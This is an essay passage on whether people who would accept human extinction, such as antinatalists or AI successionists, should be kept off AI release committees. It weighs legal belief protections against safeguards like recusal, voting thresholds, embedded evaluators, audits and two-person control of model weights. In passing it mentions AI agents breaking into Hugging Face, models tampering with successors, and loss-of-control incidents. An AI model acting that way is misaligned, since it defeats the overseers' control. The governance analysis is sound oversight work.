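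International human rights law also separates believing from acting. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 22*, adopted in 1993, permits no limits on the freedom to hold a belief, including a new or unpopular one. Governments may limit how people *manifest* their beliefs, for instance in teaching or practice. According to USCIRF's *International Human Rights Standards*, a summary by a US government commission on religious freedom, these limits must have a basis in law and be necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or other people's rights. National security is not on the list, according to CO Guide's *General Comment 22 on Article 18 of the ICCPR* (1993), but a government worried about extinction could appeal to public safety. It would find it harder to show that the virologist was manifesting her belief. She manifests her antinatalism if she approves a dangerous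 experiment because of it, but probably not if she only holds it while reading the safety data.

### Would antinatalism or successionism qualify for protection?

British law protects secular beliefs at work more than American law does. The *Equality Act 2010* forbids both private and public employers to discriminate over religious or philosophical beliefs. Tribunals decide which philosophical beliefs count by using five criteria from *Grainger v Nicholson*, a case about an employee's belief in man-made climate change. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Law Cases* lists the criteria, and the table suggests how they might apply to the belief that human extinction is acceptable.

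| Criterion | Benatar's antinatalism | Successionism |
|---|---|---|
| The person genuinely holds the belief | Depends on the person | Depends on the person; a provocative post may not be enough |
| It is a belief, not an opinion based on the information now available | Yes, because it is a moral claim | The forecast that AI will take over probably fails; the claim that this would be good may pass |
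| It concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life | Yes | Yes |
| It is cogent, serious and coherent enough | Very probably | Depends how far the holder has worked it out |
| It is worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with human dignity and others' basic rights | Probably, because it rejects killing and coercion | Probably, if replacement is voluntary; probably not, if AIs may kill people |

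The fifth criterion is very easy to meet under the Employment Appeal Tribunal's 2021 decision in *Forstater v CGD Europe and others*. Maya Forstater was a researcher who had lost work at a think tank after posting her view that nobody can change sex. A lower tribunal held that her belief was not worthy of respect. The appeal tribunal disagreed, and said that only beliefs like Nazism or totalitarianism, or beliefs that espouse violence and hatred in the gravest forms, should fail. Shocking and offensive beliefs can pass. A tribunal also may not reject a belief because it finds the reasoning weak, so an antinatalist would not have to defend Benatar's asymmetry to a judge.

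The appeal tribunal based its standard on Article 17 of the European Convention on Human Rights, under which nobody may use the convention's rights to destroy the rights of others. The belief that it would be permissible for AIs to kill everyone would seem to fail that standard, as would the efilist's wish to press the red button and end all life.

There appears to be no ruling on antinatalism, and successionism is probably too new to have produced one. The closest comparison for antinatalism may be ethical veganism, another demanding moral view about causing suffering. Qureshi reports in *Ethical Veganism Is A Protected Philosophical Belief* that a tribunal found it capable of protection in 2020, and Hadfield (2020) describes a similar result for a Stoic who worked for the supermarket Lidl in *Is a philosophical belief in Stoicism a protected belief under section 10*. But another tribunal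 treated support for Brexit as a mere political opinion, according to Spencer West's *Tribunal Rules* (2024). A tribunal could treat effective accelerationism the same way if it saw it mainly as a demand to build AI faster.

In *Kristie Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may not dismiss someone merely for expressing a protected belief, but may respond proportionately if the manner of expression is objectionable. Higgs had lost her job at an English school after sharing Facebook posts against teaching about gender fluidity and same-sex marriage. She won, partly because she had worked there for six years without complaint and nothing suggested she would treat gay or trans pupils differently. The UK Supreme Court later rejected the school's appeal, as Christian Today's *Relief for Kristie Higgs as Supreme Court denies school's appeal in Facebook* reports.

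If xAI had employed Michael Druggan in Britain and his view had qualified for protection, the company could have objected to his telling a parent "Selfish tbh", though dismissal might have been too severe for two words. Its better argument would have been that his belief concerned the product he was helping to build. The *Equality Act* allows an employer to require a particular belief, which may include the absence of one, if this is an occupational requirement and a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The exception also covers public office.

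Preventing human extinction is clearly a legitimate aim, so a tribunal would focus on whether the requirement is proportionate. An employer could defend it more easily for members of a release committee than for staff who audit the committee's expenses. But the employer would also have to show that excluding people for this belief reduces the danger, and there is little evidence that it does.

### Voters, companies and the state

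An American company has more freedom. Federal employment law forbids religious discrimination, and *Section 12* (2021), guidance from the EEOC, which enforces that law, counts some moral beliefs that involve no god as religious. Such beliefs must typically address ultimate ideas about "life, purpose, and death", and courts look for a comprehensive system rather than an isolated teaching. Social, political and economic philosophies do not count. Antinatalism concerns life and death, but it may be too isolated a conclusion. Guillaume Verdon's followers could cite his description of e/acc as a "meta-religion", but a sceptical judge could reply that it looks like an economic programme. The guidance does not have the force of law. Unless a contract or state law forbids it, a private company can probably dismiss a successionist whose view is secular.

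Voters have even more freedom to reject candidates for their beliefs. The National Constitution Center explains that a citizen who votes against a candidate because of the candidate's religion does not violate the Constitution, which restricts only the government. The difference is justified because a prejudiced voter casts only one vote among millions, whereas a statute commits the state to one answer to a disputed moral question. A researcher rejected by one company can apply to its competitors, but if only four companies build the most powerful AI and all adopt the same rule, he is nearly as excluded as he would be by statute.

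Officials who choose other officials are in between. A president can pick a science adviser who shares his outlook, and American courts allow party loyalty to count in filling policymaking posts. But the National Constitution Center calls it a "harder question" whether Article VI bars officials from considering a nominee's religion when they select or confirm him.

Senator Bernie Sanders provoked an argument over whether a nominee's religious beliefs should count against him in June 2017, at Russell Vought's confirmation hearing for deputy director of the White House budget office. Vought had written that Muslims "stand condemned" because they reject Jesus Christ. Sanders asked whether Vought thought this statement was Islamophobic, and said he would vote against him. Vought answered that he was a Christian and that everyone deserves dignity and respect. Vought's supporters accused Sanders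 of imposing a religious test, while Sanders's defenders said he was asking whether Vought would treat Muslims fairly. The Senate confirmed Vought the following year, when the vice president broke a tie.

Sanders could properly have asked whether Vought would deny Muslims equal treatment in the federal budget. He mostly asked about salvation instead, but someone can believe that his neighbour is damned and still process her pension correctly. Questioners could easily make the same mistake with a nominee who thinks the world would be better without people, by asking about the belief rather than how the nominee would act in office.

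### Armageddon and the successors

Many officials believe that God will bring the present world to an end, and some look forward to it. This is the basis of a parity argument:

1. Critics want to exclude successionists because they accept, or welcome, the end of the human world.
2. Some religious officials also accept or welcome the end of the human world.
3. There is no relevant difference between the two.
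4. It would be wrong to exclude the religious officials.
5. So it would be wrong to exclude the successionists.

Rejecting the fourth premise would be a drastic step in the United States, where a 2022 Pew Research Center survey found that 39% of adults believed humanity was living in the end times. Not all of them welcome the prospect, but a committee suspicious of apocalyptic beliefs would have to question a very large number of people.

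Ronald Reagan faced questions about his religious beliefs while he commanded the American nuclear arsenal. In 1983 he told a pro-Israel lobbyist that he wondered whether his generation would see Armageddon, the final battle foretold in the Bible. When the journalist Marvin Kalb asked about this in a presidential debate the next year, Reagan said he had discussed the prophecies as a philosophical matter. He said nobody knew whether Armageddon was a thousand years away or the day after tomorrow, and that he had never said the country must plan for it.

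In 1987 Reagan signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a class of nuclear missiles. Robert McFarlane, one of his national security advisers, told the biographer Lou Cannon that Reagan pictured Armageddon as a nuclear catastrophe and wanted missile defences to protect the country from it. If McFarlane was right, Reagan's belief in Armageddon, which alarmed his critics, made him more anxious to prevent a nuclear war. One president proves little about other believers, but anyone who predicted Reagan's conduct from the prophecy alone would have been badly wrong.

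Critics of successionism can attack the third premise instead. They might point out that religious believers expect God to end the world, whereas people are building the machines that successionists have in mind. This distinction holds for most believers, but members of Aum Shinrikyo expected an apocalypse and also made nerve gas. Les Knight's movement, by contrast, relies entirely on human choices yet threatens nobody.

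Timing seems a more promising way to distinguish successionists from people who expect the world to end. An official who thinks the end may be a thousand years away has reason to maintain the safety mechanisms on nuclear weapons, while one who expects it within a year might not bother. Successionists usually have the next few decades in mind. But by that test, someone who expects the end soon would be more worrying than a successionist who wants a century of research on machine consciousness before anyone hands over power.

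A believer might also say that the end of the world is not extinction, since God will raise the dead. Successionists similarly claim that what matters about us will live on in AI. To an outsider who doubts both claims, billions of people die in either case, so the distinction between the end of the world and extinction depends on accepting the believer's theology.

What matters is whether someone would hasten the end. An official who would start a war to fulfil a prophecy is unfit for office, as is an engineer who would release a lethal AI to make way for its successors. There is no sign that Reagan would have started such a war, and a successionist who waits for the public's permission is unlike that engineer. The parity argument is therefore strong against the value test, which is only about whether extinction would be bad. It has little force against the consent test, which excludes anyone,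 religious or not, who would impose the risk without permission.

### Reasons other people can accept

The liberal philosopher John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that when officials decide fundamental questions, they should rely on reasons that citizens of different faiths and philosophies could reasonably accept. On this view, an official may hold unusual beliefs, provided he can justify his decisions to people who do not share them. John F. Kennedy made a similar promise in 1960, when some Protestants feared that a Catholic president would obey the Pope. He said he would decide in the national interest, and would resign if his office ever required him to violate either that interest or his conscience.

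This approach rules out the dangerous reasons without asking anyone to give up their philosophical beliefs. The virologist could vote for an experiment because it would probably lead to a vaccine, but not because a leak would prevent births. A member of a release committee could argue that a model would cure diseases, but not that it would be a better heir to the Earth than humans.

But people can offer a respectable reason and act on another. If the evidence about a model is ambiguous, a successionist can find something in it to support release. His colleagues can examine the reason he gives, and may notice if he reads every doubtful result as favoring release, but a decision may go wrong before they have seen enough of them to recognize the pattern.

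The leader may also object that he cannot accept "humanity must survive" as a reason any more than others can accept his reasons. Rawls would answer that the leader owes his fellow citizens fair terms of cooperation, which rule out a plan to let them die against their will. This seems right as long as humans are the only citizens. If some AIs turned out to be conscious, we might owe them a justification too, and "because you are not human" would be a poor one. Even then, their claim to fair treatment would not give them a right to replace us.

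Other theorists think asking for good reasons is too trusting. In 1937 Karl Loewenstein, a German lawyer who had fled the Nazis, coined the term *militant democracy* for a democracy that defends itself against people who would use its freedoms to abolish it. Germany's postwar constitution lets its highest court ban parties that seek to destroy the democratic order, and Article 17 of the European Convention on Human Rights is based on the same idea. The argument is that if a society may shut out people who would end its democracy, it may surely shut out people who would end the society itself.

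But even militant democracies usually require more than a belief before restricting someone. In 2017 Germany's Constitutional Court refused to ban the far-right National Democratic Party. The judges found its aims unconstitutional but saw no realistic chance that it would achieve them. By that standard, an obscure blogger who hopes AI will replace us should be left alone, but there is reason for concern if the head of a leading AI laboratory has the same hope.

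The case of Dorothea Vogt is even closer. West Germany dismissed her from her job as a schoolteacher in the 1980s because she was an active member of the Communist Party. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1995, by ten votes to nine, that this violated her freedom of expression and association. It noted that nobody had accused her of indoctrinating her pupils and that teaching languages carried no inherent security risk. A successionist with a long record of careful work could use the first point in his defence, but the second would help the people trying to remove him, because a seat on a release committee does carry an inherent security risk.

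### What if the majority is wrong?

The discussion so far concerns the rights of people who would accept human extinction. Another objection is that some of these people might be right, or might at least notice something everyone else has missed.

Majorities have often been confident and wrong about morality. They have defended slavery, denied women the vote and imprisoned men for having sex with each other. We are probably making comparable mistakes now. The people who first notice a mistake are usually a minority, and the majority will take longer to learn from them if it keeps them out of influential posts.

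Exclusion can silence people without an official ban. Around 1785 Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, wrote an essay arguing that the law should not punish sex between men. He did not dare publish it, and it first appeared in print in 1978. A researcher who thinks digital minds might deserve a share of the world's resources could also keep quiet if saying so would end her career, even if she did not want humans to disappear.

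Dan Hendrycks's essay "Suicidal Compassion" treats utilitarian influence at AI companies as an insider threat. In the forum discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a commenter complained that Hendrycks takes an unwelcome conclusion as proof that impartial utilitarianism is false. The commenter argued that slave owners would also have found its conclusions unwelcome, since it would have required them to free their slaves.

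This is a good reply to anyone who thinks unpopularity refutes a moral theory, but a much weaker defence of replacing humans. The majority who accepted slavery ignored the people it harmed, who were desperate to be free, whereas the majority who object to replacement would themselves be harmed by it.

Another commenter argued that Hendrycks's appeal to common sense also counts against Eigenism, his own theory of why people may favour those close to them. According to the commenter, a table in the paper on Eigenism gives the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. If that reading is accurate, most people would reject this result too, and Hendrycks could hardly use their agreement as the standard for who should influence AI.

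A third participant argued that successionists have no good reason to hurry, because an AI with arbitrary goals would not pursue anyone's wellbeing, including its own. Someone replied that an AI told to maximise its own wellbeing might do so very well and still wipe out humans. Both may be right, in which case an AI could satisfy a successionist and still kill everyone else.

Serious doubts about the value of survival also come from people who are not trying to promote AI. In *A good exit*, Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong our species are partial ones, which come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He thinks impartial reasons will eventually favour hastening its end, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two. *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* describes its writer's fear that humanity ought to go extinct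 and that people who fight extinction are causing astronomical harm. A broad enough test could exclude both writers, although Handfield is discussing the distant future and the other writer is horrified by the idea.

The best answer to the argument from moral error is that some errors are much harder to correct than others. Later generations can change their minds if we wrongly insist on surviving, but there will be no later generations if we wrongly accept extinction. A society that expects to have made moral mistakes should therefore be especially reluctant to do anything that ends its ability to discover them. Unfairly excluding a few people from power is also a correctable error, because the rule can be repealed.

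This answer is convincing about the decision to risk extinction. It is a weaker reason to exclude people for their beliefs, because a society could refuse to take irreversible risks and still let Handfield sit on the committee. The case for exclusion also depends on the claim that excluding such people makes extinction less likely.

Without evidence for that claim, appeals to irreversibility justify excluding almost any group that somebody suspects of being slightly careless, from believers in Armageddon to people who sleep badly. Suppose somebody guesses that excluding such a group would lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion. That would save about eight lives in expectation if we count only people now alive, and about 500,000 if we add the 500 trillion future people Carl Sagan estimated. But excluding the group could just as easily raise the risk by one in a billion, for instance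 if it included several good safety researchers, and nobody can measure differences that small.

Exclusion can also be hard to undo. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission withdrew the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. A review board had found him loyal but counted his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb, among other things, against him. The government vacated the decision in 2022, 55 years after he died. With AI, the consequences could last even longer. If the people who remain build their values into systems that later run much of the world, the excluded view may never be considered again. That would be a serious loss, though a smaller one than extinction.

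### Who would apply the test

Oppenheimer's case also shows how a rival can use a security process. Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, was Oppenheimer's personal enemy and received FBI reports on his conversations with his own lawyers. The concern about security had a basis, since Oppenheimer had communist friends and had once lied to investigators, but the standard was vague enough for Strauss to combine those facts with a disagreement about policy.

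People who have suffered under a test can also feel this temptation. The US Supreme Court observed in *Torcaso* that many colonists who had fled religious oaths in Europe were willing to impose their own once they had the power. The burdens then fell on whichever faiths were too weak to control the legislature.

Labels about the end of the world are particularly easy to misuse. In 1981 James Watt, Reagan's interior secretary, told Congress that he did not know how many generations there would be before the Lord returned, and that the country had to leave enough resources for them. A story later spread that he had said Christ would return after the last tree fell. The journalist Bill Moyers repeated it and apologised to Watt in 2005. The story made Watt seem unfit to manage public land, although he had actually argued for looking after it. Secular labels can spread in the same way, as when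 Elon Musk called Kamala Harris an "extinctionist".

Anyone who judged whether a leader would accept human extinction would probably have an interest in the result. An administration could accuse people at companies that criticise it of being extinctionists. A company could exclude an engineer who wants to delay a profitable model on the grounds that the engineer is a utilitarian. A competitor could circulate an old philosophy paper by someone in line for a government post. An independent panel would be better, but its experts would probably come from the same companies, universities and movements as the people they were judging.

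Supporters of exclusion can reply that people also abuse ordinary background checks, which nobody proposes to abolish. They are right that the possibility of abuse is not decisive. But a charge of being "pro-extinctionist in practice" is harder to rebut than a charge of hiding debts, because the official cannot produce bank statements and has to dispute somebody's interpretation of his hopes. A published definition, a requirement to quote the person's own words in context and a right of appeal would protect many innocent people, but they would also show a careful successionist what not to say.

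Oliver Ellsworth, later chief justice of the United States, argued in 1787 that religious tests were "utterly ineffectual", because men of loose principles would comply outwardly and the tests would exclude only honest ones. According to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Religious Test Clause*, James Madison thought the oath to support the Constitution, which Article VI requires, served essentially the same purpose as a religious test.

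A release committee could borrow the idea by having its members swear to obey whatever limits the public sets on AI, regardless of what they think humanity is worth. An unscrupulous member could swear falsely, as Ellsworth would have expected. But if he then broke the promise, his colleagues could prove it from his actions.

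## Limits on decisions instead of tests of belief

Opponents of belief tests could propose not only an oath but also duties, votes, outside reviewers and laws that limit what any leader can do, whatever he believes. All of these would face a hard test if the company appointed the engineer who applied for the release committee, because he is a sincere successionist.

### A duty to keep people alive and in charge

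A company's charter or a statute could forbid the company's leaders to approve any project they have reason to believe would seriously raise the chance of human extinction or of people losing control of AI. Similarly, a trustee who thinks the beneficiary is foolish still has to manage the money in her interest, and she can sue him if he doesn't.

This duty, like Rawls's approach, would limit the reasons the engineer can give. But if he told the committee that a better mind is worth a 5% risk to humans, he would also be admitting a breach of the duty.

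If the duty is to preserve "humanity", someone who agrees with Robin Hanson that AIs are our descendants could believe he had fulfilled it even as the last people died. A safer version would name the human beings now alive and any children they choose to have. The antinatalist lecturer could accept that version too, since it obliges nobody to have children. The drafters would also need to set a threshold for acceptable risk, because a ban on any added risk would rule out almost every new AI model.

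Someone must also be able to sue before the harm happens, because nobody could sue after human extinction. Courts usually act after the harm, as in California's suit against OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

The main American agreement on AI safety is much vaguer than this. In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes its central aim, which is for companies to have controls ensuring that their technology "behaves as intended".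 That is sensible protection against a malfunction, but it doesn't rule out an AI takeover that a leader intends.

### Stepping aside

AI companies already have conflict-of-interest rules for outside reviewers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

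A company could treat a successionist view in the same way for a short list of named decisions. The list might include letting an AI design its successor without human review, or publishing a trained model's *weights* (the numbers that make it up), which nobody can take back once they are online. Before each of these decisions, committee members would say whether they would accept human extinction for the sake of something else. Anyone who answered yes would sit out the vote.

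If the engineer is as candid as Michael Druggan, he will probably comply. He would lose one vote and keep his job, so he has less reason to hide his view than he would under a ban. But he may think this vote decides whether something of immense value ever exists, which would give him a strong enough reason to lie. Convictions, unlike shareholdings, often leave no records that a colleague can look up.

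Recusal also leaves a senior person's other powers intact. A chief executive who sits out a vote may still have chosen the people who wrote the recommendation, set their deadline and decided their bonuses.

### Five votes

Requiring several people to approve a decision limits the damage one person can do, even if nobody discloses anything. Suppose each of five board members has a 10% chance of approving a project whose risk is unacceptable. One member deciding alone errs 10% of the time. If the board decides by majority and the members err independently, at least three of them have to make the mistake together:

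- exactly three err: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81%
- exactly four err: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.045%
- all five err: 0.1⁵ = 0.001%

The total is about 0.9%, less than a tenth of the rate for one person.

Real board members are rarely so independent. If the same founder hired all five, and they have the same friends and own the same shares, they will often be wrong together. Suppose that in half of all cases the five think alike and in effect cast one vote. The board errs in 10% of those cases and about 0.9% of the rest, or about 5.4% overall. Requiring more votes hardly helps. Even unanimity leaves an error rate of 5%, because the extra votes add no information when all five think alike.

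The table shows the chance that the board approves an unacceptable project if the engineer joins it and votes for every risky project, while the other members still err independently.

| Members who always vote yes | Three votes needed | Four votes needed | Five votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| One | 5.2% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Two | 27% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Three | 100% | 19% | 1% |

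Under majority rule, one determined successionist raises the error rate to 5.2%, slightly less than the 5.4% for a board that has no successionists but whose members think alike half the time. So a company that kept out the engineer but filled the board with the founder's friends would gain nothing. If approval takes four votes, a board that includes the engineer does better than an ordinary majority without him. A board also does better than that majority if he steps aside and three of the remaining four members have to agree.

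Higher thresholds also block good projects. If each member has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, a majority rule blocks about 0.9% of them, a four-vote rule 8% and a unanimity rule 41%. A board that required unanimity for everything would lose many useful medicines, so it makes sense to reserve the stricter rules for irreversible steps.

A board does better on these numbers when its members make different mistakes. The antinatalist lecturer may be wrong about birth, but she is unlikely to overlook a danger for the same reason as an executive whose fortune depends on the release. A company can seek this variety without banning any view, partly by looking at easily verified facts such as where people have worked and who has paid them. But it has to avoid giving several seats to people who would all vote yes, since three such members control a majority.

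The White House accord includes a board committee, but its four layers of control do not include a vote on releasing a model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that each company should designate an independent committee to oversee its safety controls, receive reports from staff and outside auditors, and make sure that problems get fixed.

### Evaluators inside the company

A board that relies on the company's own account of a model may approve something dangerous without knowing it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that every company building the most advanced AI permanently admit outside evaluators. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would have "employee-like access", check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains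 models and the finished product. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* adds that they would get desks, badges and company laptops. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, gives a good reason for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders used to examine a model shortly before its public release, but a model could do serious harm inside the company long before then, for example by tampering with its successor. Apollo's example is the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The trouble arose during development, well before outsiders would have tested the final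 version.

Anthropic has gone further towards Amodei's proposal than OpenAI has. In October it gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* says that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, needs approval to publish. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

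In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but concludes that they don't fulfil Altman's pledge. They are short pilots, and none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR's first assessment covers a single large training run. In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The assessors did win some protection, as Apollo says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

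Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Whoever is right about the dismissals, an evaluator with a badge and a laptop will learn much less if employees are afraid to talk.

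Good evaluators would do most to restrain the complacent executive, who puts the risk at one in a million. If they showed him it was closer to 10%, he would probably stop, because he doesn't want anyone to die. The engineer might agree with the 10% estimate and go ahead anyway. The evaluators could expose him if he hid a bad result, and a published warning might lead others to intervene. But under Amodei's proposal, the evaluators' job is to check and report, and somebody else has to stop the release.

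Illinois made some outside review compulsory when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Large developers must commission an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York have similar laws without the audit. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to the software distributor Carahsoft. The developer's safety framework must also cover the risks of using models internally, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), so the law applies before a model's public release.

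The statute, as DLA Piper (2026) quotes it, calls for an "independent audit of compliance". An auditor can catch a company that breaks its own rules, but may find little fault with one whose rules are too lax. A leader who would accept a 10% risk might try to write a framework that allows it, then comply fully. The fines are also small for companies of this size, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can seek them.

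The law's whistleblower provisions might do more about the engineer than its audits, because a colleague is much more likely than an auditor to hear him say in casual conversation that the risk doesn't matter. The provisions take effect in January 2027, a year before the audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Permission for steps nobody can undo

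A legislature could take the gravest decisions away from companies. It could forbid certain steps, such as letting AI systems develop their successors with no human involvement, unless the legislature or an agency it has authorised approves them.

Some recent proposals would put partial limits on companies' decisions. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) recommends a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and rules on the overall pace of development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that, under this outline, the government could block models it judged unsafe, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Embedded evaluators lack the power to block a model. Amodei opposes a general pause, while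 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

A law that binds Amodei is useful even if Torres is wrong to count him as a pro-extinctionist, because it also binds other people. Its supporters don't have to settle what he thinks about digital minds.

Four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, but Congress may not pass a law setting such limits soon. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects the Democrats to hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats after the 2026 elections. President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, supporters might need 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

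A law alone would not stop a successionist willing to release a model in secret. To prevent that, the company also needs physical limits, such as a system in which no single employee can copy the weights or switch off the monitoring. Militaries apply the same idea to nuclear weapons by requiring two people to act together.

Legislators also need a recognisable step to vote on. Critch and Tsimerman's story about robots and solar panels has no such step, because no company ever proposes to replace humanity. A law meant to prevent that outcome would have to require earlier votes, such as one before AIs can own property or before solar farms take over land that people need for food.

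### People who can change the rules

The most serious objection to all these limits is that they depend on people who want them to work. Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own reviewers, which NDTV reports is a concern among experts. Illinois has developers hire their own auditors, and the White House accord has no common auditor or testing method. Leaders also decide what a duty means when a case is unclear, and they can often rewrite the duty.

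Anthropic has already changed one of its safety promises. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without fully defining the fourth. Anthropic answered that a 2024 revision had replaced the old policy, and that its current policy did state which capabilities would trigger the fourth level. But the current policy lacked the detailed tests for early warning signs that the original promise had included. A successionist in charge could use the same freedom to revise promises, so this is a problem even if Anthropic cares about human survival.

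Better rules can make this harder. Skadden notes that the Illinois law requires a developer to publish any material change to its safety framework within 30 days and give its reasons. A charter could also require a year's notice and an outside body's consent before anyone weakens the duty to protect human life. A regulator could assign auditors instead of letting companies pick them. But a founder who controls his company may be able to wait until someone appoints a friendlier regulator.

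The objection is right that character and belief still matter, but it justifies scrutiny only of the few people who can undo the other protections by choosing the evaluators, rewriting the duty, dismissing board members or moving the weights alone. In a company of 1,000 there might be a dozen such people. A board should ask them about human extinction and also find out how they behaved the last time a rule stood in the way of something they badly wanted. Checking their past behavior would also reveal an executive who cares about humanity but breaks his promises when money is at stake.

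The case for questioning the other 988 is much weaker, because they can't do much alone if the controls work. The engineer could write software, or even hold one of five votes where approval takes four, but he should not choose the evaluators.
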